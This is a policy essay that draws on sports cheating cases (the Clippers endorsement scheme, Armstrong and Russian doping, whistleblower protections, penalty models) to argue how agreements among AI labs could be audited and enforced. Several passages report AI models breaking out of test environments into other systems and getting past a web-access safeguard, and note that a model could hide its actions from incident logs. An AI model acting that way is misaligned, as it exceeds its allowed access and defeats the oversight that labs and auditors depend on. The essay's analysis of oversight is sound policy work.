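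In June 2020 Gillian Zucker, who ran the Clippers' business side, introduced Robertson by email to three companies that wanted the team's business. She wrote in each email that the company had asked for the introduction. The investigators didn't believe that all three had asked within six days, during a pandemic, while the season was suspended. By the end of August all three had signed endorsement deals with Leonard, worth $18 million in total. He did very little in return. The investigators could confirm only that he visited a military base once and signed some memorabilia.

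The scoreboard maker Daktronics gave them the clearest account of the arrangement. When it was bidding to equip the Clippers' new arena, the team wanted some business in return, and a Clippers executive said this meant paying Leonard $3 million a year for two years. Later the team decided to spend more on the scoreboard and told Daktronics to pay Leonard more too. The company agreed to another $2 million because it feared losing the contract.

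Aspiration's deal was bigger, at $7 million in cash and $5 million in shares a year for four years. Its executives saw no sense in paying so much for Leonard until they heard that the Clippers would send more business their way. "We should be fine if it's cashflow neutral," one wrote. The first draft of a separate contract, for offsetting the carbon emissions of an arena owned by the Clippers' owner, Steve Ballmer, set the annual payment to Aspiration at $7 million. If everyone had followed that plan, the accounts would have looked like this each year:

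| Whose accounts | Cash | Description |
|---|---|---|
| The arena | Pays $7 million to Aspiration | Carbon offsets |
| Aspiration | Receives $7 million and pays $7 million | A sale, and an advertising cost |
| Leonard | Receives $7 million from Aspiration | Endorsement income |

Each of these entries could pass an ordinary audit, and the problem appears only when someone compares all three. Ballmer and Zucker said that a consultant had calculated the cost of the offsets, but the consultant told investigators that the Clippers had given him a budget of $28 million. Ballmer approved the arena contract knowing that Aspiration would otherwise drop the deal with Leonard.

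The investigators were more cautious about whether the team had directly funded the earlier endorsements. The Clippers paid two of the three companies $10 million each for "consulting" before those companies signed with Leonard. A witness whom Wachtell Lipton considered credible called one of these contracts a ruse to supply money for Leonard. But that evidence came late, and the lawyers were still trying to corroborate it when they published.

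The NBA fined the Clippers $30 million, took away five first-round draft picks and suspended Ballmer for a year. It also suspended Zucker for a year and another executive for six months, and ordered Leonard to pay $700,000, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *NBA announces fines, punishments for LA Clippers* (2026). Leonard said he had not known that anyone meant to get round the cap. Hong (2026) reported in *Clippers fined $30 million as owner Steve Ballmer is suspended* that Ballmer's lawyer at first called the inquiry a "witch hunt". Less than two weeks later, Ballmer paid the fine and dropped the idea of a legal challenge, though he still disputed some of the findings, according to ABC News.

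The league had fined the same team $250,000 in 2015 for trying to arrange an endorsement for another player. It had also looked into Leonard's arrival in 2019, and the Clippers denied agreeing to his uncle's requests. The league then required teams to report any such request, and trained the Clippers' leaders in the rules that December. The investigators found no sign that the team ever reported one, and a duty to report is weak if only the people who would have to report the breach know about it.

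The NBA also had no power to make sponsors cooperate, though the team and the player had to. Of the four sponsors, the insurance broker Lockton refused, and the wireless company Boingo stopped cooperating after giving answers that the investigators didn't find credible. Aspiration's records were available largely because it had gone bankrupt and a trustee controlled them. During the inquiry, the league's commissioner, Adam Silver, said that from everything he had been told the Clippers were "fully cooperative", according to TSN's *The latest on the NBA's investigation into the LA Clippers*, but the final report describes them as sometimes slow and obstructive.

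This is a serious concern for AI labs because of how they depend on a few suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, and Google owns DeepMind. These ties aren't wrong in themselves, but if an agreement limited computing, a supplier could run part of a lab's training and record it as its own research. Auditors would need to see the supplier's books as well, so an agreement should require labs to include that access in their contracts with cloud and chip companies.

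### The White House accord

On the day the Premier League announced its verdict on Manchester City, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for his AI company, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

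1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

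In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The order is odd, since companies have to choose auditors a month before the standards for the audits are due. It may reflect a wish to get started, and auditors can spend the first month learning how the companies work.

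This structure resembles what large companies already do with their finances, and it is better than having no outside check. But the accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, though its text allows that laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It also doesn't limit how fast a lab may develop AI. A company could pass every audit while racing as hard as before, because its controls might work as designed and still be too weak for its next model. The accord doesn't cover any Chinese labs.

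Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already followed several of the practices. They also had guardrails of the kind described in the first layer, but these didn't always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An auditor who checked only that the mechanism existed and was switched on would have passed it.

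### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. This is normal in business, and most auditors care about their reputations. But a firm that wants to keep a client has a reason not to be too strict, and a lab can look for one that asks easier questions. Few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier lab, and some of them may also want other work from the same companies.

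The NBA chose the investigators itself rather than leaving the choice to the Clippers. Silver acknowledged that "ultimately, we're paying their bills", according to theScore, but said the firm worked independently of the league office. This arrangement also has a conflict of interest, since a league may not want to embarrass one of its richest owners, but it avoids the simplest problem, which is a team choosing who investigates it.

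AI labs could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could use it to assign each lab an auditor and replace that auditor every few years. A lab could not then reward a lenient auditor. If a government agency ran the fund, the labs would also have less need to negotiate with each other, which might reduce their antitrust risk. These suggestions draw on the sports cases and on common worries about auditors, and no lab has proposed to give up choosing its own auditor.

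What the auditor measures is at least as important. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, developed over decades, for deciding whether a company has recorded a sale correctly, but there is no comparable standard for how well a lab must control its models. The six companies plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will have a large say in what they are audited against. As Deutscher notes, the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits last year, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. The framework is a starting point, but a standard that satisfies business customers may not cover the risk of a lab losing control of a model it never sells.

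A useful standard would have to separate whether a control operated as the lab described from whether it was good enough. An accountant could check from records, for example, whether every new model went through the promised tests before staff used it. Judging whether those tests were good enough to catch a dangerous model takes technical experts and often a fresh evaluation. If an audit report mixes up the two questions, readers may assume a model is safe because the lab followed its procedure.

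Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the lab's board. It has some force because directors can dismiss a chief executive. But rivals can't see the report, so it can't help them decide whether to hold back, and the public can't see it either. The Premier League published almost a thousand pages on Manchester City. Labs couldn't safely reveal that much, but the auditor could publish a page stating which commitments it checked, for what period, and whether the lab kept them. A regulator could read the rest in confidence.

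### Lab records an auditor could check

**Computing power** is the closest thing a lab has to a team's spending. Formula One sets its cap in dollars, but for labs it seems easier to count chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, and ignore what anyone paid. A dollar cap is a poor choice because related parties can sell to a lab at a discount. If the limit were $1 billion and an hour's use of a chip cost $2, a lab could buy 500 million chip-hours. If its parent company charged it $1.25, it could buy 800 million. A valuer could try to correct the price, but the market for the newest chips changes quickly and much of it is private.

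An auditor could compare the lab's logs with cloud bills and chip sales. The Clippers case suggests that a false entry is harder to maintain when another company keeps its own record of the same transaction. Nvidia has signed the accord and sells chips to most of the industry, so its sales records would be a valuable check if it agreed to share them. They wouldn't cover chips that Google designs for itself.

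**Staff time spent on safety** would probably lead to disputes like Red Bull's over what counts. A racing team wants to count fewer costs, while a lab that had promised to spend a fifth of its research time on safety would want to count more hours. Suppose the lab has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 120 do work that anyone would call safety research, and another 80 teach models to follow instructions better, which makes the models safer but also easier to sell. The share is 20% if those 80 count and 12% if they don't. Timesheets wouldn't settle that, so the rule would have to list which kinds of work count. Even then, a lab could keep its promise with people who achieve very little, because hours measure effort.

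**Incident logs** record occasions when a model did something it shouldn't have. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta have reported incidents of their own. An auditor can easily check whether a logged incident happened, but it is much harder to discover what the lab left out, whether by oversight or on purpose. An honest lab may also look worse than a careless one because its log is longer.

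Auditors could estimate the gap by searching for incidents themselves. If they read a random sample of records of what the lab's models did and found 40 incidents, 30 of which were also in the lab's log, the log would seem to contain about 75% of all incidents. A log with 300 entries would then imply roughly 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400 incidents in all. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate assumes that incidents the auditors can find are as likely to be in the log as those they can't. If a model hid its actions well, or if someone deleted the records, both staff and auditors would miss those incidents, and the true number would be higher than 400.

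## Getting evidence from insiders

Drug tests missed the two most notorious doping schemes of this century because the organizers knew how the tests worked. In both cases, participants described the scheme, and laboratory results mostly helped confirm their accounts.

### Lance Armstrong's teammates

Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and always pointed to the drug tests he had passed. Cycling officials repeated his claim of about 500 tests, though their federation later counted about 215 samples of its own. In August 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) banned him for life and cancelled his results back to 1998. It had opened the case without a positive test.

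USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*, published that October, describes how Armstrong's team avoided failing drug tests. Riders injected EPO into a vein in the evening so that a test the next morning would find nothing. If a tester came too soon, they didn't answer the door. A saline drip could thin a rider's blood in about 20 minutes, and one rider said the team usually had an hour's warning. Once, when Armstrong had recently taken testosterone, his teammate George Hincapie texted him that testers were at the hotel, and Armstrong dropped out of the race.

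According to *Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*, USADA had sworn testimony from 26 people, including 15 riders. Eleven were Armstrong's former teammates. USADA also had records showing that he had paid more than $1 million to a company controlled by the doctor who planned his doping. A French laboratory had retested six of his 1999 samples for research and found EPO in all of them, but it hadn't followed the procedure for a formal positive. USADA said it would have gone ahead with the case without any samples.

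Several people had spoken up years earlier, and Armstrong made them pay for it:

| Who spoke | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Emma O'Reilly, team masseuse | A journalist | Armstrong sued her and a newspaper for libel |
| Filippo Simeoni, rider | An Italian court | Armstrong told him during the 2004 Tour, "I can destroy you" |
| Betsy Andreu, a teammate's wife | Arbitrators | Armstrong called her "vindictive" and "bitter" in the media |
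| Prentice Steffen, team doctor | A French newspaper | His new team removed him for a time |

The case against Armstrong changed when his former teammate Floyd Landis came forward. Landis had won the 2006 Tour, lost the title after a positive test and spent years denying that he had doped, so telling the truth meant admitting that he had lied. He met USADA on 20 April 2010. Federal prosecutors were starting a criminal inquiry, and USADA held back for most of the next two years out of respect for it. In June 2011, after news reports that Tyler Hamilton, another former teammate, was helping the prosecutors, Armstrong confronted and threatened Hamilton in a restaurant. After the prosecutors dropped their inquiry in February 2012, USADA interviewed most of its witnesses within three months and charged Armstrong on 12 June. The Code set an eight-year limit for bringing charges, but USADA ruled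 that Armstrong's concealment had suspended it.

Landis also sued Armstrong under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. He could do this because the US Postal Service had sponsored the team on condition that it followed cycling's rules. He would have had no such claim if the sponsor had been a private company. Almost eight years later, in 2018, Armstrong settled for $5 million, and Landis received $1.1 million of that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lance Armstrong Agrees to Pay $5 Million to Settle False Claims Allegations*. Armstrong did not admit liability, but he also paid $1.65 million towards Landis's legal costs (Cyclingnews' *Lance Armstrong settles federal lawsuit for $5 million*).

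### The Stepanovs and Grigory Rodchenkov

Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya was an 800-metre runner who doped under the system he was trying to expose. In 2010 he began secretly sending WADA details of how the system worked. By his account, reported in SBS's *WADA knew about Russian doping for years*, WADA took no action, and one of its officials eventually advised him to go to the media.

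3 Wire Sports' *WADA did not just sit idly by* argues that WADA didn't ignore the whistleblower for four years. WADA had no formal power to run its own investigations until a new Code took effect in 2015, and passing his information to the Russian agency would have endangered him. WADA may have taken him seriously and still been the wrong place to send a report, because it couldn't do much with one.

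Yuliya secretly recorded coaches and other athletes, and the German channel ARD broadcast the couple's evidence on 3 December 2014. They left Russia and went into hiding. WADA then set up a commission, which published its findings in *The independent commission report #1* (McLaren, Pound and Younger, 2015) 11 months after the broadcast and about five years after Vitaly's first message. Yuliya asked to run at the 2016 Olympics as a neutral athlete, but the International Olympic Committee refused, partly because she had doped. 3 Wire Sports noted, as an athlete deciding whether to speak surely would have, that the same decision would probably let most of the Russian team compete.

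Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes. He lost his job after the commission accused him of destroying samples, and he fled to the United States. In February 2016, two former heads of Russia's anti-doping agency died within weeks of each other. That May, Rodchenkov told The New York Times that during the 2014 Winter Olympics he and others had swapped athletes' dirty urine for clean urine at night, through a hole in the wall of the Sochi laboratory. This time WADA had an investigator's report within about two months. It confirmed that the Moscow laboratory had protected doped athletes on the state's behalf. Russia charged Rodchenkov with crimes, and he has lived in hiding in America since.

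More tests would not have exposed this scheme, because Rodchenkov, who was in charge of the tests, was part of it. He was also one of the guiltiest people involved, as those who know the most often are. A reporting system that only accepted people who had done nothing wrong would have turned away Landis, Rodchenkov and Yuliya Stepanova.

### What sport now offers people who talk

Athletes have several reasons to stay silent besides fear. In a small set of interviews that Whitaker, Backhouse and Long published in 2014, British track and field athletes said they would report doping, while rugby league players said they would keep to a code of silence. Loyalty seems to matter more when athletes would be reporting a teammate they rely on in every match. Cyclists had a similar code, which they called *omertà*, and many of them would have had to confess their own doping to report anyone else's.

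Sports bodies have since reduced the punishment for athletes who confess. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who gives "substantial assistance" in exposing others can have up to three quarters of a ban suspended, and WADA can agree to more in exceptional cases. Six of the riders who testified against Armstrong were themselves suspended, as Canadian Cycling Magazine's *USADA's Reasoned Decision against Lance Armstrong* reports. They served six months instead of the usual two years. Clean riders who lost to them may reasonably feel that six months was too short.

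In 2017 WADA opened a confidential reporting platform called Speak Up, run by its investigations department. That year an insider gave the department a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. When Russia handed over the official version in 2019, investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted and altered records. The data has since supported sanctions against more than 200 Russian athletes. Auditors of AI labs face the same problem, since a lab might edit its records, and a single copy from an insider could help them more than a long inspection.

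The United States went further in December 2020 with the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which made organising doping at major international competitions a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Act doesn't apply to athletes who only dope themselves. Because such conspiracies are now federal crimes, the laws against threatening federal witnesses protect people who report them, but the Act provides no reward for reporting.

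### California's law for AI employees

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects some employees who report problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out who may report what:

| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
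| Any employee | A suspected violation of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague able to correct it |
| Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague able to act |
| Contractors | Nothing under this law | – |

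*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also be helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An employee worried about a new model may find it hard to say whether 40 or 60 people would die.

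Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The channel would help with problems that directors don't know about, but much less with a breach they had approved.

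Under SB 53, the fine for retaliating against an employee is at most $10,000, while fines for other violations can reach $1 million. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is probably the stronger deterrent, because the company must then show that it had another reason for its decision, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

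The offices that receive reports also have limited powers. The Institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A Californian who reports a dangerous but legal project could end up in much the same position as Vitaly Stepanov in 2010.

Labs could use SB 53 to support pacing. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, and any employee may report a failure to do so. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day limit on internal use into its framework, breaking the limit could become a violation of state law that its staff could safely report. This is an inference from the law's text. One weakness is that a company may change its framework and has 30 days to publish the change and a justification, which is longer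 than the 14-day wait.

### Federal and European law

No federal law protects AI whistleblowers in general. Laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers usually cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

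Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but think it leaves gaps. The bill's threshold for protection is much lower than California's, which seems right, because a warning is most useful before anyone knows how many people will be harmed.

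Europe's protection is broader on paper. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and relatives as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing to a recipient with real power, because it accepts confidential reports and can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the AI Act doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, and the directive may do little to protect a researcher in San Francisco.

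### Contracts, shares and dismissals

A legal right to speak does little to help someone who could lose a fortune by using it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

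Employees who own shares in a lab lose money when a disclosure hurts the company, even if the lab never threatens to take those shares away. Olympic swimmers don't own part of their swimming federation, so getting evidence from insiders may be harder at labs than in sport.

Employees also watch what happens to colleagues. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he removed sensitive details before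 sharing anything (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss, and a company needs to control who shares its secrets. But the dispute is bad for outside evaluation either way. Embedded evaluators depend on conversations with staff, and careful staff will say very little if they don't know what they may tell an evaluator.

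### Two public warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

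David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken. He argued that its habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterward "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures.

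Both men warned about how the companies work, and neither reported a secret breach of a specific rule. Landis told USADA who had doped, with what and when, and investigators could check each claim. Nobody could check Coxon's statement that way, and there was no common rule for Anthropic to have broken.

Warnings can still prompt action. Senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill two days later, and people close to the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation (LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But an agreement between labs would also need the other kind of evidence, and it would need people who are still in their jobs, because someone who has resigned can't report what has happened at the lab since they left.

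### A reporting channel for all the labs

Large breaches are hard to keep secret if people are willing to talk. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If only five know, the chance is 10%. A large training run needs many people and a lot of equipment, so insiders could be good at exposing one. They would be less likely to expose a few researchers who used a new model too early.

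This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but on Armstrong's team people's decisions depended on what the others did. Dozens of people knew about the doping for years and mostly kept quiet, then talked once Landis had come forward and investigators questioned them. So it makes sense for a reporting channel to let the first person have their report held until a second person confirms it, and for investigators to approach colleagues quickly.

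Insiders' reports need to reach someone who can act on them. The best recipient would be a government agency with the power to enter a lab, copy its logs and question staff. An outside evaluator could also receive reports, but it would need the lab's permission to stay. The agreement should name the recipients and state that talking to them never breaks a confidentiality agreement, which would settle in advance the kind of dispute OpenAI had with its researchers.

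Staff would also need to know what counts as a breach. Investigators could check a report that "the company began a training run above the agreed limit on 3 March" against power use and chip logs within days, but a report that "the company is being reckless" would give them nothing specific to check. Protection should cover contractors, who do much of the testing, and people who took part in the breach. Sport's experience suggests offering leniency to those who took part if they come forward early.

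Rewards are harder to get right. An employee with $2 million in shares who thinks reporting has an even chance of costing him all of it would need a reward of about $1 million to break even. If he received 22% of the penalty, Landis's share, the lab would have to pay about $4.5 million. SB 53's highest penalty, $1 million, would give him $220,000. A share of the penalty might also tempt him to wait while the breach, and his reward, grew. A reward that doesn't depend on the size of the penalty and shrinks the longer he waits would avoid that. Plenty of people would report without any money, as the Stepanovs did, but it seems unwise to rely on people that brave.

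Rewards could also attract false reports, and an employee with a grudge or a friend at a rival lab might make one even without a reward. A report, like a first alarm from a test, should therefore lead only to a closer look, and nobody should be punished on one person's word. USADA supported its witnesses' testimony with bank records, emails and blood values, which it needed because several of the witnesses had lied before. The law should protect people who had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, even if they were wrong, as California's does. Anyone who knowingly invents a breach should lose that protection.

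Trade secrets are a problem because a report about a training run may describe how the lab trains. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing reports on. A federal law from 2016 also lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Breaking a purely private agreement between labs might not count as a violation of law, which is another reason to put the agreement into a statute. The recipient of a report, like an outside auditor, could then tell the other labs about a breach without revealing anyone's methods.

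Such evidence would be hard to get from a Chinese lab. The Stepanovs and Rodchenkov had to leave Russia to expose a doping scheme that the state protected, and an engineer in Beijing or Shanghai who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors might risk even more. An American who reported a secret government project they worked on could also face prison. Both governments could promise not to punish such reports, but each would have to trust the other not to break that promise in secret. Insiders are therefore likely to be much more useful for policing an agreement among American labs than one between countries.

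## Punishing breaches and keeping the enforcer independent

Proof of a breach deters future cheating only if punishment follows. Economists say that to deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be greater than the gain. If a competitor gains 10 by breaking a rule and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be above 100.

That figure assumes he keeps what he gained. If he has to give it back, a further penalty above 90 is enough. The table shows both cases for a gain of 10.

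| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed if he keeps the gain | Penalty needed if he loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 190 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 40% | 25 | 15 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

Taking back the gain from a breach makes a big difference only when detection is good. Better detection lowers the penalty needed in every row. For example, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 40% cuts the penalty from 200 to 25.

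### Why sport takes away more than money

Suppose that breaking a spending limit raises a football club's chance of winning the title by 20 percentage points. If the owner values the title at £100 million, the breach is worth £20 million to him, so he would still break the limit if he were certain to be fined £10 million. An owner who values the title at £500 million would break it even if the fine were almost £100 million.

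A league can't know what a title is worth to each owner, so it can't choose the right fine, but it can deduct points. If the deduction lowers a club's chance of winning by more than the overspending raised it, no owner gains by overspending, however rich he is. Similarly, Formula One cut Red Bull's testing time, the NBA took draft picks from the Clippers, and anti-doping bodies cancel results and ban athletes.

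*Doping in sport* (Mohan, Ng and Hazari, 2005) found that fixed fines and bans are more likely to control doping among poorer athletes than richer ones. They also work better on athletes who can expect to earn a lot, presumably because a ban costs those athletes more. The paper also considered a fine that rises with the quantity of the drug. An AI agreement could likewise make the penalty grow with the size of an illegal training run. Under a fixed penalty, a lab that had gone slightly over the limit would lose nothing more by going far over it.

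Bans also end. According to Oxera's *Unsportsmanlike conduct* (2018), just over 1% of the athletes at the 2016 Olympics had returned from an earlier doping penalty, and a quarter of those won medals. Even if they were all clean by then, a talented young athlete might reasonably conclude that he could get caught once and still have a career.

### How the prizes affect the penalty

Haugen (2004), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, modelled doping as a game between two athletes and found that it is very often a prisoner's dilemma. He also found that weak anti-doping work can leave everyone worse off than having no anti-doping work at all. If the penalties are too small to change anyone's choice, the athletes still take drugs and also risk punishment.

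*The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extended this to any number of equally good athletes. In its model, a doped athlete always beats a clean one, and clean athletes never test positive. Each athlete compares the prize he can expect with the expected penalty, the chance of exposure times the loss it would cause. If prizes fall in equal steps from first place to last, everyone cheats when the expected penalty is below a threshold, and nobody does when it is above. With other prize structures, some may cheat while others don't.

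Suppose five labs compete for prizes worth 50 in total. The table applies the model to two ways of dividing them, assuming that each lab definitely cheats or definitely doesn't:

| Expected penalty | Prizes of 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 | One prize of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | All five cheat | All five cheat |
| 10 to 12.5 | None | Four |
| 12.5 to 16.7 | None | Three |
| 16.7 to 25 | None | Two |
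| 25 to 40 | None | One |
| Above 40 | None | None |

If all five labs follow the rules, each gets 10 on average. If only one lab cheats, it gets 20 when the prizes are evenly spaced, a gain of 10, and 50 when the winner takes everything, a gain of 40. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the penalty must therefore be above 100 in the first race and above 400 in the second to deter cheating. If labs believe that the first to build self-improving AI will win nearly everything, penalties that would work in an ordinary industry will be too small.

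Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, replied to Haugen that some athletes also value fair play. This can turn the dilemma into a game in which everyone would rather stay clean if the others do. Penalties then matter less than reassurance that the others will comply, as in Grace's game about AI.

### Punishing winners more than losers

Real competitors are rarely equal. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models a favourite and an underdog who each secretly decide whether to dope. The drug helps the underdog more, because the favourite would probably win anyway.

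For example, suppose the favourite wins 80% of the time when both players are clean, a doped player always beats a clean one, and doping costs 45% of what winning is worth. In equilibrium, the favourite dopes 58% of the time and the underdog 42%, and the favourite's chance of winning falls to 73%. He dopes largely to protect himself, since he is certain to lose if only the underdog dopes.

Berentsen then added tests that make mistakes. The International Olympic Committee punished a positive test equally wherever the athlete finished. He compared this with a scheme that punishes the winner more than the loser. The next example uses his model with invented numbers. Winning is worth 100, and the favourite wins 95% of clean contests. The test catches 20% of users and wrongly flags 5% of clean athletes. Doping costs nothing in itself. This is what the underdog can expect if the favourite is clean:

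| Penalty for a positive test | Underdog stays clean | Underdog dopes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 for either player | −0.7 | 40 |
| 480 for either player | −14.7 | −16 |
| 400 for whoever finished first, 0 for the other | 8.3 | 0 |

A penalty of 200 is too small to stop the underdog from doping. A penalty of 480 would deter him, but the risk of a false alarm would then leave a clean underdog better off not competing. Punishing only the player who finished first solves both problems. A doped underdog always finishes first and so still risks the penalty, while a clean one seldom wins and so is seldom punished for a false alarm. The favourite has no reason to dope under this scheme either.

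Berentsen showed that such a scheme can work where equal penalties fail and can need fewer tests. He also found that a moderate equal penalty may stop the favourite from doping but not the underdog, partly because the underdog can now win if the favourite is disqualified.

Based on the model, an AI agreement should probably punish a breach more heavily if it puts a lab in the lead. Smaller labs might also be more willing to join if a mistaken finding of a breach couldn't ruin them. But even a lab in last place should face some penalty because, unlike a doped athlete who finishes last and does little harm, a careless lab could still cause a disaster.

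### Penalties that slow a lab down

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a penalty that slows developers down instead of fining them. In their model, as in the experiment with 172 pairs, unsafe work is faster but risks a ruinous setback. But in the model, a safe developer can also slow an unsafe rival down, which slows its own work too.

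If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers face a dilemma when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, the group does better by taking the risk, so punishment only delays useful work. Above it, developers choose safety without punishment.

Nobody knows the real risk in advance, so *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a rule that punishes only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise. Developers who refuse to promise can take risks without being punished. In the model, this rule gives good results whether the risk is low or high, and whether rivals or an outside institution do the punishing.

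The scheme is attractive when a setback ruins only the developer who took the risk, as in these models, but much less so if the setback could kill people outside the company. A lab could then avoid all penalties by declining to sign, which is the hold-out problem again.

### Why enforcers hold back

An enforcer who catches a cheat still has to decide to punish him, and sports bodies have often had reasons not to. If the chance of discovery is one in ten and the chance that the enforcer then acts is one in two, the chance of punishment is only one in twenty, and the penalty needed to deter cheating that gains 10 rises from 100 to 200.

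Cycling's federation both promoted the sport and policed it. In 2015 an independent commission set up by the federation reported that the federation's leaders had seen Lance Armstrong as the man to revive cycling after the Festina doping scandal. They accepted a backdated prescription after he tested positive for a steroid in 1999, and they let him return to racing in 2009 before he had been available for testing for the required six months. He also gave the federation $125,000 for anti-doping work. The commission found no proof that he had paid to hide a positive test, so the federation apparently favoured him without being bribed.

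Fear of lawsuits also shaped how cycling dealt with EPO. In the 1990s no test could tell injected EPO from the body's own, so the federation measured the share of red cells in riders' blood and suspended anyone above 50% for at least 15 days as unfit to ride. Berentsen thought it used this health argument to avoid legal disputes. Marco Pantani lost the 1999 Giro d'Italia to such a suspension while leading the race, but he wasn't formally guilty of doping.

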